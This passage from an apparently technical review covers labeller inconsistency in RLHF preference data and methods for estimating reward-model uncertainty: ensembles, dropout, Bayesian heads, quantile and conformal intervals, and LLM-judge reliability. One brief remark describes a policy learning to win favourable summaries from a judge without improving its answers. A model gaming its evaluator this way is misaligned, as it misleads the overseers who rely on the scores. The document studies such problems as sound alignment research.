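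Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum from no signal to strong signal. Each of their examples consists of two or three ratings, out of 100, that one person gave to the same response.

| Kind of label | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
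| Measurement artefact: the person misreads the response or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference: the person has a real view, though it may be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

They recommend four checks. Asking the same question later mainly detects non-attitudes, and rewording it detects constructed preferences. Swapping the order of the responses detects careless answering. Comparing answers to different questions about the same value shows whether the person has a coherent position. None of the four reveals when one labeller always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Detecting that difference takes interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

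The examples come from PRISM, where the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical responses ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because these cases include only ratings that had changed, the 57% share of non-attitudes can't be applied to all PRISM labels. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. Some ratings may have changed because of earlier turns in the conversation.

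In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. One researcher judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent, but in 17% of cases a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The rate of inconsistency depends heavily on which pairs count as comparable. For PRISM, the main analysis reports inconsistent ratings in 20% of 683 pairs of similar items, while a robustness check at the same similarity threshold reports inconsistency in 55% of 43,933 pairs.

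### Does filtering remove noise or people?

The best-known result in the paper concerns what happens when developers drop inconsistent labellers. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The measure behind both figures is not based on repeated questions. For each labeller and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculate

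inconsistency ratio = variance of the labeller's ratings within the theme / variance expected for the same number of that labeller's ratings picked at random.

A ratio near 1 means that the labeller's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. This has been interpreted as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it can also happen when a labeller judges each prompt by what it asks for. Suppose five prompts about animal cruelty range from a question about the law to a request for a graphic story. One labeller rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to what each prompt asks for. Another finds the whole subject repugnant and rates them all about 90. If both use the scale equally widely elsewhere, the first labeller has the higher ratio and would be filtered out first, though neither has been inconsistent.

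Labellers with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than those with above-median ratios. This gap is as consistent with some labellers condemning whole topics as it is with noise, because people who condemn whole topics would rate the milder prompts in those topics higher. Dropping either half of the labellers would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points if both halves gave equally many ratings.

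To study flipped verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five labellers per prompt and took the majority. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of labellers, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half, compared with drawing from everyone. Some close verdicts would flip with any change of pool, and the appendix gives no comparison with halves chosen at random. The 18.6% is therefore good evidence that the choice of labellers matters, but weak evidence that the filtered verdicts are better. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

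Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio among 97 labellers, so filtering out inconsistent labellers does not seem to target a particular demographic group. But it does remove a point of view, because the labellers dropped are more permissive about harm.

Repeating questions is a fairer test, but it can still exclude people with real preferences. Someone who picks A 70% of the time gives the same answer twice only 58% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from coin-tossing (50%) on 20 repeated items. Suppose eight labellers have this 70% lean towards A and two always pick B. A gets 56% of the votes. If the eight fail the repeat test and the developer drops them, B gets every remaining vote. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a lean can be worth training on, and suggest giving these labels less weight instead of excluding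 them.

Filtering out a labeller is easiest to defend when they show no consistent preference when asked the same question repeatedly, or when they rate obvious failures highly. If the filter removes anyone else, the developer should report the results with and without it, and compare the views of the people removed with those of the people kept.

### Modelling the people

Instead of removing people who differ, developers can model the differences. The simplest way is to fit a separate score for each group, such as users in different countries, but this hides disagreement within each group and requires someone to choose the groups in advance. The reward-feature model that Barreto and colleagues built at Google DeepMind goes down to individuals. It gives person h the score

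r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y),

where φ is a list of features of the response that the model learns from everyone's labels and w_h is that person's own list of weights. If the features happened to be brevity and warmth, someone who wants short answers and doesn't care about tone would have weights of roughly 1 and 0. For a new user the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, which takes about 30 comparisons.

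In tests with 500 simulated users, the model predicted about 70% of preferences correctly after ten comparisons from each user. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. But each simulated user had fixed likes and dislikes among 13 measurable features, such as length. The researchers also used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of people, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Neither test shows how well the method works for real individuals, who might reverse several of their 30 comparisons the next day.

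Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep one score for everyone and let the reliability of the labellers vary:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q · (r(A) − r(B))).

The factor q depends on recorded facts about the labeller, such as age or education. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a labeller with q = 2 picks A 88% of the time, one with q = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and one with q = −1 picks it 27% of the time. The method estimates q and the scores together and puts a confidence interval around each score. These intervals are wider than those calculated by treating all labellers as equally reliable, because q is uncertain too. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, about 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

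Those simulations drew their data from the same model that the method assumes. With real labellers, the method would treat a difference in values as a difference in reliability. Low-income students who often disagreed with the majority because they wanted to hear about a grant would get a low or negative q. The interval would then describe how precisely the data determine a shared score that may not exist. Personal details may also predict reliability poorly, since they explained little in PluriHarms.

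Each approach needs information that a merged dataset no longer contains:

| Approach | What the record must keep |
|---|---|
| Publishing individual labels | Every vote, with an anonymous code for each labeller |
| Consistency checks (Ghafouri and colleagues) | The codes, which items are repeats or rewordings, when each was judged and in what order the responses appeared |
| Distribution of scores (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Every vote before merging; the criterion behind each one, if developers want to explain a wide spread |
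| Group models | The labeller's group for each vote, and how the developers defined the groups |
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | The codes, and a set of comparisons from each new user |
| Confidence intervals with varying reliability (Liu and colleagues) | The personal details used to estimate reliability, for every vote |

Developers with a fixed budget also have to choose between more labellers and more labels from each. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's loss on its training labels can differ from its loss across the whole population. With m labellers who judge n pairs each, the limit is roughly proportional to

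√((V_within / n + V_between) / m),

where V_within is the variance of the loss within a person and V_between is its variance between people. More labels per person shrink only the first term, so the limit never reaches zero with a fixed set of labellers. For a fixed total number of labels, it is lowest when every label comes from a new random draw of a labeller.

Checking each labeller's consistency takes more labels per person, so the same budget covers fewer people. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, so each labeller would judge roughly 190 to 400 items. A budget of 10,000 labels would cover only about 25 to 50 people. A developer could compromise by giving most labellers a few pairs each and repeating items only for a smaller group, as long as the record shows which labels came from which group.

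## How is a reward model's uncertainty estimated?

A standard reward model, a scalar model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, outputs a score but no estimate of how far off it might be (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*). Developers have to add that estimate. Most methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, meaning how much the score would change under another model that fits the training data about equally well. Others predict how much people's ratings would vary, or measure how far past scores were from trusted ratings.

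### Why a small score difference is not an uncertain score

The difference between two responses' scores is an unreliable measure of a reward model's uncertainty, though *RewardUQ* lists several studies that use it. If the scores are equal, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50% preference. A reward model can make this prediction because it had too little relevant training data, or because it was trained on many similar pairs and people do like both responses equally.

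To tell these cases apart, each score needs its own interval, r ± c · u, where u is the estimated uncertainty and c is a multiplier that the developer chooses. The highest plausible chance of preferring A to B then comes from A's upper bound and B's lower bound:

P_upper(A preferred to B) = σ(upper(A) − lower(B)).

The lowest plausible chance that an answer is preferred comes from combining the lower bound of its score with the upper bound of the other answer's score. Suppose two answers to a common cooking question both score 1.0 ± 0.1. The predicted preference lies between 45% and 55%, and more labels would hardly change it. If two answers to a legal question in a rarely seen language both score 1.0 ± 2.0, the score difference is still zero, but the predicted preference could be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

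A large difference in scores can be just as misleading. A gap of 4 predicts a 98% preference, but if each score could be off by 2, the true gap could be as small as 0, which predicts a 50% preference.

### Ensembles

Developers measure an ensemble's disagreement in three steps:

1. Train K reward models on the same preference pairs, each with a different random seed. The seed sets the starting values of any new layers and the order in which the model sees the data. Some developers also give each model a different random sample of the pairs.
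2. Score the new response with every model.
3. Use the average as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty:

r(x, y) = (1/K) · Σ r_k(x, y)

u(x, y) = √( Σ (r_k(x, y) − r(x, y))² / (K − 1) ).

The reward models in an ensemble are trained on the same data, so their disagreement shows where the data don't determine the score. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), ten reward models with the same training data and settings gave widely varying scores to one short answer about who created Superman.

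Ensembles differ mainly in how much of the network their members share. An ensemble of K full models shares the least and needs the most compute and storage, with K training runs, K stored models and K passes through a large network for every response. Even these models usually start from the same pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also built ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each five times. Members pretrained separately can differ in how they represent a text as well as how they score it, but few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times.

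An ensemble of small heads takes less compute because the large model runs only once per response. A frozen language model turns the response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and K small networks, the heads, each turn that embedding into a score. The heads could easily learn to give the same scores, so *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head's parameters close to their random starting values. The heads' scores then still differ where the training data provide little information. This disagreement reflects uncertainty about how to score an embedding, but not about the embedding itself. If the frozen model gives nearly the same embedding to two responses, one with a correct drug dose and one with an incorrect dose, every head will give them nearly the same score.

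Low-rank adapters (LoRA) fall between the two. Each member keeps the shared weights W of a layer and adds a small correction of its own:

W_k = W + B_k · A_k,

where A_k and B_k are thin matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Members can therefore learn to represent responses differently, and storing them costs little. Scoring is still expensive, because each adapter changes the computation throughout the network and the response has to pass through it K times.

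If the members are language models that give verdicts in words, they produce probabilities instead of scores. Their disagreement can then be measured with entropy, as in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which applies the following formula to an ensemble of adapters at each token they generate:

epistemic part = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction).

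H is the entropy, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. If one member predicts 90% for response A and another predicts 50%, the average prediction of 70% has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the entropies of the two individual predictions average 0.73 bits. The epistemic part is the difference, 0.15 bits.

An ensemble with few members gives an imprecise estimate of uncertainty. For normally distributed scores, Hahami and colleagues give the typical relative error of the estimated variance as √(2/(K − 1)), where K is the number of members. The error is 71% for five members and 47% for ten, and reducing it to 10% would take 201. A five-member ensemble can separate strong disagreement from near-agreement, but it can't reliably rank cases with similar uncertainty.

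### Centring the scores

The standard deviation above has a flaw. Because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, each member can shift all its scores for a prompt by its own constant. Suppose three members score two responses to the same prompt:

| | Response A | Response B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Member 3 | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 5 | 0 |

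The members agree completely about the two responses, yet the standard deviation of each response's score is 5. The minimum and median of the raw scores are just as meaningless, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out. These free constants may also partly explain why the scores for the Superman answer vary, because they are raw scores for a single response.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training by adding a penalty to the loss:

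η · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²,

averaged over all preference pairs, with a small weight η. The penalty is lowest when the two scores add up to zero. It would push all three members towards 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the standard deviation of each score towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and describes it as a crucial step that developers often overlook.

Developers can also centre the scores after training. Every member scores the same reference responses to a prompt, and the developer subtracts each member's average on those responses from all of that member's scores for the prompt. A third option is to calculate the standard deviation, across members, of the difference between two responses' scores instead of using individual scores, because each member's constant cancels in the difference.

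Centring doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. A centred score of 1 means a response is better than the others paired with that prompt, and those may all be poor. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, don't have this problem, because the ratings fix the zero point.

### A worked example

Five ensemble members score two responses to one prompt, after centring on the same reference responses:

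| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| Response B | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.46 |

B's mean is 0.8 higher than A's, and from the means alone the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 69% of labellers would prefer B. With c = 1, A's interval runs from 1.93 to 2.07 and B's from 1.34 to 4.26. These intervals overlap, so the ensemble's preference for B is not confident by *RewardUQ*'s definition. Combining the bounds as before gives a probability between 33% and 91% that a labeller prefers B.

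The uncertainty comes from member 5. Without it, B would have a mean of 3.45 and a standard deviation of 0.13, and its interval would lie well above A's. Member 5 may have had an unlucky training run, or it may be the only member that detected a flaw in B. The standard deviation can't show which, so it is worth keeping each member's score and having someone read the response.

The result also depends on c. The intervals overlap only when c is above about 0.52, so a developer who used half a standard deviation would have called B a confident winner. Using one standard deviation doesn't guarantee any particular coverage either. The usual 68% figure applies to a normal distribution with a known spread, and B's five scores don't look at all normally distributed. A record that reports "confident" preferences should therefore state K, c and the method of centring.

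### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, score the same response K times with a different random selection (called a mask) each time, and take the mean and standard deviation of the scores, as they would for an ensemble.

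*RewardUQ* tests this on a policy trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities imply a reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when comparing the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Dropout is applied just before the policy's final layer, so for each response only that layer runs repeatedly and the rest of the network runs once. The method needs one training run instead of K, although that run fine-tunes the whole policy.

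It is less clear what the spread means. For a simple linear output layer with weights w and embedding z, dropping each value with probability p and scaling up the rest to compensate gives

variance of the score = (p / (1 − p)) · Σ w_i² z_i².

The number of training pairs affects the result of this formula only through the weights. With the weights fixed, raising the dropout rate from 10% to 50% triples the standard deviation, even though the evidence about people's preferences hasn't changed. The spread shows how much a score depends on particular parts of the embedding, which is at best an indirect sign of epistemic uncertainty.

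### A Bayesian linear head

This method calculates which other output layers would also have fit the data, without training them. It uses one frozen language model and one linear output layer, so the reward for response y to prompt x is r(x, y) = w · z, where z is the response's embedding and w is the layer's weights.

1. Start with a prior, which states how plausible different weights are before any data. The usual one is a normal distribution around zero with variance 1/λ for each weight.
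2. Find the most probable weights, ŵ, by minimising the summed cross-entropy loss plus (λ/2) · ‖w‖².
3. Measure how sharply this total rises as the weights move away from ŵ. The answer is a matrix called the Hessian:

H = Σ p(1 − p) · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over all training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and p is the predicted chance of that choice.

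4. Approximate the posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the data, by a normal distribution with the same peak and curvature. This step is the Laplace approximation:

w | data ≈ N(ŵ, H⁻¹).

5. The uncertainty of a score is then

u(x, y) = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ).

In a simple example, the model has a single feature, such as politeness, and λ = 1. The responses in each training pair differ by 1 on that feature, and the model gives each response close to a 50% chance of being preferred, so each pair adds about 0.25 to H. The uncertainty of a response with z = 1 is 1 with no data, 0.5 after 12 pairs and 0.1 after 396. But if the two responses in every pair were equally polite, z⁺ − z⁻ would be zero and the uncertainty would stay at 1 however many pairs people labelled.

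Anything in the embedding that depends only on the prompt cancels in z⁺ − z⁻, which is the zero-point problem again. Preference pairs therefore never reduce the uncertainty about it, and this uncertainty can inflate u for a single response. When comparing two responses, it is better to put the difference between their embeddings into the formula in step 5. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version that scores each response relative to the average of the other responses sampled for the prompt, and calculates the probability that this relative score has the wrong sign. If the relative score is 0.8 and its uncertainty is 0.4, that probability is about 2%.

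The method adds little computation. According to Hahami and colleagues, it needs a single pass through the network plus a matrix-vector product, whose computation grows with the square of the embedding's length d. For d = 4,096, the product takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with billions for the pass itself.

*RewardUQ* simplifies the Hessian further by leaving out the factor p(1 − p), which the developer would otherwise have to recalculate for every pair whenever new labels changed the weights. The uncertainty then depends only on which responses were paired, not on which ones people chose. Leaving out the factor also makes each pair count as at least four times as informative as it is, since p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25. In the example, the uncertainty after 396 pairs would be 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the developer would have to correct for this by adjusting c.

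A Bayesian head, like an ensemble of heads, captures uncertainty only about the last step, which maps the embedding to a reward. Both methods take the frozen embedding and the Bradley–Terry model as given.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues' model for hidden context predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each score. *RewardUQ* describes a variant in which random noise shifts both scores and the logistic function then converts their difference into a preference.

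Predicting a mean and a variance for each score takes one model and one forward pass, but preference labels constrain the variance only weakly. A mean difference of 1 without noise and a mean difference of about 2 with a standard deviation of 2 on each score both predict that the response with the higher mean will be preferred 73% of the time, so no number of labels on that pair can distinguish them. The variance has to be estimated from the pattern of preferences across many pairs, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the noise.

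The predicted variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. On an unfamiliar prompt, the variance is extrapolated, just as the score is, and may be small even there. Covering epistemic uncertainty as well requires combining methods. With an ensemble of such models, a developer can add the average predicted variance (aleatoric) to the variance of the predicted means (epistemic). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents both in one model. It treats the internal representation of a response as random to reflect ambiguity in people's preferences, and the last layer's weights as random to reflect uncertainty about the model itself.

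### Quantile regression

A mean and a variance describe a lopsided distribution badly. If most people rate a joke 8 out of 10 but some find it offensive and give it 1, a symmetrical interval understates the low ratings. Quantile regression directly predicts several points of the distribution, such as the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile of labellers' ratings.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model with one output per quantile, using the pinball loss:

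loss = τ · max(0, e) + (1 − τ) · max(0, −e),

where e is the observed rating minus the predicted quantile and τ is the quantile's level. For τ = 0.9, a rating 1 point above the prediction costs 0.9 and a rating 1 point below costs 0.1. The total is smallest when about nine times as many ratings fall below the prediction as above it. The median serves as the score, and the distance between a high and a low quantile serves as the uncertainty, all from one pass.

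The pinball loss compares a prediction with an observed number, so this version needs numerical ratings, not just preference pairs. The quantiles mostly capture aleatoric variation. A model trained on too little data will predict the wrong quantiles, and the loss doesn't reveal this on new prompts.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction checks intervals against ratings the model has not seen. It works with any score, including one from an off-the-shelf judge. The simplest form is split conformal prediction:

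1. Set aside n responses with trusted ratings and keep them out of training.
2. Score them and record the size of each error.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, for example 10%, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. Take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. Give every new response the interval r ± q.

With 99 calibration responses and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. With eight, q would be the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval is infinitely wide. A finite 90% interval requires at least nine calibration responses, and a finite 95% interval requires at least 19.

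The interval is guaranteed to contain the trusted rating at least 90% of the time, even if the reward model is bad, although a bad model will have wide intervals. The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration responses and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new response's error is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90.

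In this simple form every interval has the same width, so it can't show which scores are less certain. Pan, Yang and colleagues get varying widths by combining it with their quantiles, which divide the rating scale into bands of equal probability. For each calibration response, they find the smallest number of neighbouring bands for which the narrowest block of that many bands contains the actual rating. They then apply the ranking rule to these counts. If the rule gives eight bands out of ten, each new response gets its narrowest block of eight bands, which might run from 6.0 to 7.0 for one response and from 3.0 to 8.5 for another. They use these widths in UARM, their method for training a policy.

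The basic guarantee is an average over all responses, so intervals that cover 95% of ratings on nine-tenths of the prompts and 45% on the remaining tenth still achieve 90% overall. Pan, Yang and colleagues prove a stronger result that holds for nearly every individual response, but only as the calibration set becomes infinitely large. They also assume that the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and that the ratings for each response have a single peak, which is false when half the labellers rate a response very high and half rate it very low.

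Optimisation breaks exchangeability, because the policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the calibration set. Weighted conformal prediction tries to correct for this by giving more weight to the calibration responses that resemble the new ones. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies with data from other sources, gives each calibration error the share

w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n + w_new),

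where w says how much more common that kind of response is now than it was in the calibration data. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old responses from new ones. If it gives a certain kind of response an 80% chance of being new, after training on equal numbers of both, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They repeat this at every training step, and note that UARM's calibration doesn't explicitly correct for such shifts.

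The new response's share of the total weight counts as an infinitely large error. If 99 calibration responses have a weight of 1 each and the new one has a weight of 12, its share is 11%. That exceeds the 10% miss rate, so the interval covers the whole scale, which is reasonable for a very unfamiliar response.

Lee and colleagues calculate the weights from a language-model judge's short summary of each response, because weights based on full texts would be unstable. They therefore have to assume that responses with the same summary have about the same distribution of true ratings before and after optimisation. A policy that learns to get more favourable summaries from the judge without improving its answers violates this assumption, which would make the intervals too optimistic.

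Estimating the weights also weakens the guarantee. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) notes that exact finite-sample guarantees are generally unattainable when the shift has to be estimated. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that in policy optimisation the new data depend on the old, and that suitable weights are difficult to calculate, which has limited practical use.

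Even a valid interval covers only the trusted rating, so it can't reveal a mistake that the raters themselves made.

### Asking a language-model judge more than once

Developers who use an off-the-shelf judge can't repeat its training, so they often run it several times on the same prompt and treat the variation in its answers as uncertainty. This measures how much chance affects one model's answers to one prompt at a given temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is.

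A judge's sampling temperature can greatly change its apparent uncertainty without changing its accuracy. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, while the correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended ranking stayed at about 0.88.

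Running a judge repeatedly on the same comparisons identifies those where its verdict is unstable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on 29 tasks at temperature 1 and found that about 14% of their verdicts changed on a rerun. The median rate per task was only 4% to 6%, but verdicts on the least stable tasks changed about half the time, so a single verdict on those tasks is not a reliable label.

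A judge can give stable verdicts that are still wrong. For example, a judge that always picked the first response would have perfect test–retest reliability. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature 0, showing each pair of responses in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had test–retest reliabilities above 0.95, but their rates of choosing the first response were 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Most newer models in the test did better, though GPT-5.4 was still 8.3 points off.

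Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found the same problem with scores. Twelve judges each marked 977 Portuguese exam essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One or two calls were enough for a reproducible score, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. More calls would make each judge's average steadier but would not narrow this gap. Comparing different judges reveals some of this error, but not the part they share.

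A judge can also be asked to state its uncertainty. Banerjee and colleagues asked language models to imagine a diverse population rating a text from 1 to 100 and to give a range of scores, wider if people would disagree. They treated every score in the range as equally likely, so a range from 40 to 70 has a variance of 30²/12 = 75 and a standard deviation of 8.7. The range is the model's guess about aleatoric variation, in this case disagreement among raters. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) warns that self-reports, token probabilities and repeated sampling are often biased, unstable, overconfident or expensive.

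Human ratings provide a better check than repeated sampling. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts conformal intervals around a judge's scores without retraining the judge or changing its prompt. Repeated sampling won't reveal that a judge is consistently 100 points too harsh, but the judge's errors against the human ratings in the calibration set will widen the interval.

The table compares the methods. K is the number of ensemble members, dropout masks or calls, and d is the length of the embedding.

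| Method | Cost | Source of error captured |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of full models | K training runs, K stored models, K passes per response | Limited data and chance in training; also chance in pretraining if members have separate pretraining |
| Ensemble of small heads | K small heads, one pass through the large model | Limited data for scoring a fixed embedding |
| Ensemble of low-rank adapters | K adapter training runs, little storage, K passes | Limited data for adapting and scoring the representation, but not flaws in the shared base model |
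| Monte Carlo dropout before the last layer | One training run, one pass plus K repeats of the last layer | Dependence on particular parts of the embedding, an indirect sign of limited data |
| Bayesian linear head | One head and a d × d matrix, one pass plus about d² multiplications | Limited data for the last layer |
| Mean and variance | One model with two outputs, one pass | Variation in labels, if the assumed noise is right |
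| Quantile regression | One model with several outputs, one pass, numerical ratings | Variation in ratings, including lopsided variation |
| Conformal intervals | Trusted ratings held out from training, little computation; new responses and a classifier at each step if weighted | Total error against the trusted ratings, on average and under exchangeability |
| Repeated sampling from a judge | K calls | Randomness in the judge's output at the chosen temperature |

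## Can the uncertainty estimates be trusted?

An uncertainty estimate is trustworthy if it is larger where the reward model makes larger errors. Nobody can observe the true score of a response, so researchers test the estimates against labels they kept out of training. Most of these tests measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, but a reward model can score well on them even if its uncertainty estimates are nearly useless.

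### Calibration of the predictions

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predicted preferences into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with how often labellers made that choice:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) · |observed frequency − average prediction|.

Suppose a reward model predicts the labels of 100 preference pairs. For 60 of them, it predicts a 60% chance that labellers will choose its favoured response, and they choose it 33 times, or 55%. For the other 40, it predicts a 90% chance, and they choose it 32 times, or 80%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

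A low ECE is easy to achieve. The favoured response won 65 of the 100 pairs, so a model that predicted 65% every time would have an ECE of zero, even though it gave easy and hard pairs the same probability. Errors in opposite directions also cancel within a bin. If a model predicts 80% for 40 pairs and is right on all 20 pairs about cooking but only 12 of the 20 about law, its accuracy is 80% and the bin shows no error.

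ECE also uses only the predicted probabilities. A developer could shuffle the uncertainty estimates among the responses at random without changing it.

### Bounds and confident mistakes

*RewardUQ* adds measures that do depend on the uncertainty estimates. One of them, expected bound calibration error (EBCE), measures how far labellers' choices fall outside the lower and upper limits that the score intervals put on each preference probability. Researchers group the predictions into bins by lower limit and count a bin only if labellers chose the response in question less often than the bin's average lower limit. If that average is 80% and labellers chose the response 75% of the time, the bin adds 0.05 times its share of the predictions to the error. If the average is 60%, the bin adds nothing. Upper limits give the same total, because the upper limit for A over B is one minus the lower limit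 for B over A.

Very wide intervals get a perfect EBCE because limits of 0% and 100% are never violated. Very narrow intervals are also penalised only lightly. When intervals have zero width, both limits equal the prediction. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, so each overestimate has a matching underestimate of equal size, and only the overestimates violate the lower limit. The EBCE is then half the ECE, or 0.035 in the example above.

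The most useful measure for a developer is how often the model is confidently wrong. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap, which gives four possible outcomes. Here is an invented result for 100 pairs:

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response has the higher score | 40 | 40 |
| Rejected response has the higher score | 4 | 16 |

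The model is confident and right in 40% of its predictions, and confident and wrong in 4%. It is wrong in 9% of its confident predictions and 29% of the others, so its intervals contain information about where it errs.

*RewardUQ* combines these rates into a ranking score. With accuracy a, the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, it is

score = confident-right rate / (a + 0.2 · (1 − a)) − confident-wrong rate / ((1 − a) + 0.2 · a).

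The model in the table scores 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.37. With zero-width intervals, all its predictions would be confident and it would score 0.80/0.84 − 0.20/0.36 = 0.40. The ranking score can therefore favour a model that reports no uncertainty. The weight of 0.2 is a compromise between rewarding accuracy and well-placed confidence. With a weight of zero, the model in the table would score 0.30, and the same model with zero-width intervals would score 0. When the researchers tuned each method, they first excluded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01. This rule excludes a model with zero-width intervals unless its ECE is 0.02 or less.

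### What the comparison of methods found

The ETH Zurich researchers compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 masks, and a Bayesian linear head. Some of the base models were general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that other developers had already trained for reward modelling on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout need more computation, so they tested those methods only up to 4 billion parameters.

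They chose the settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs, and also trained each model on two other datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They tested all the models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The base model mattered more than the method. The two methods that use a frozen embedding did much better with a Skywork model than with a general-purpose one. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which also adjust how the network represents a response. Most earlier studies used general-purpose models, so their results may understate how well the frozen-embedding methods can perform.

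Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in large models. As size increased, the rate of confident correct predictions rose faster than the rate of confident wrong predictions fell. Small models mostly predicted preferences close to 50%, and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%.

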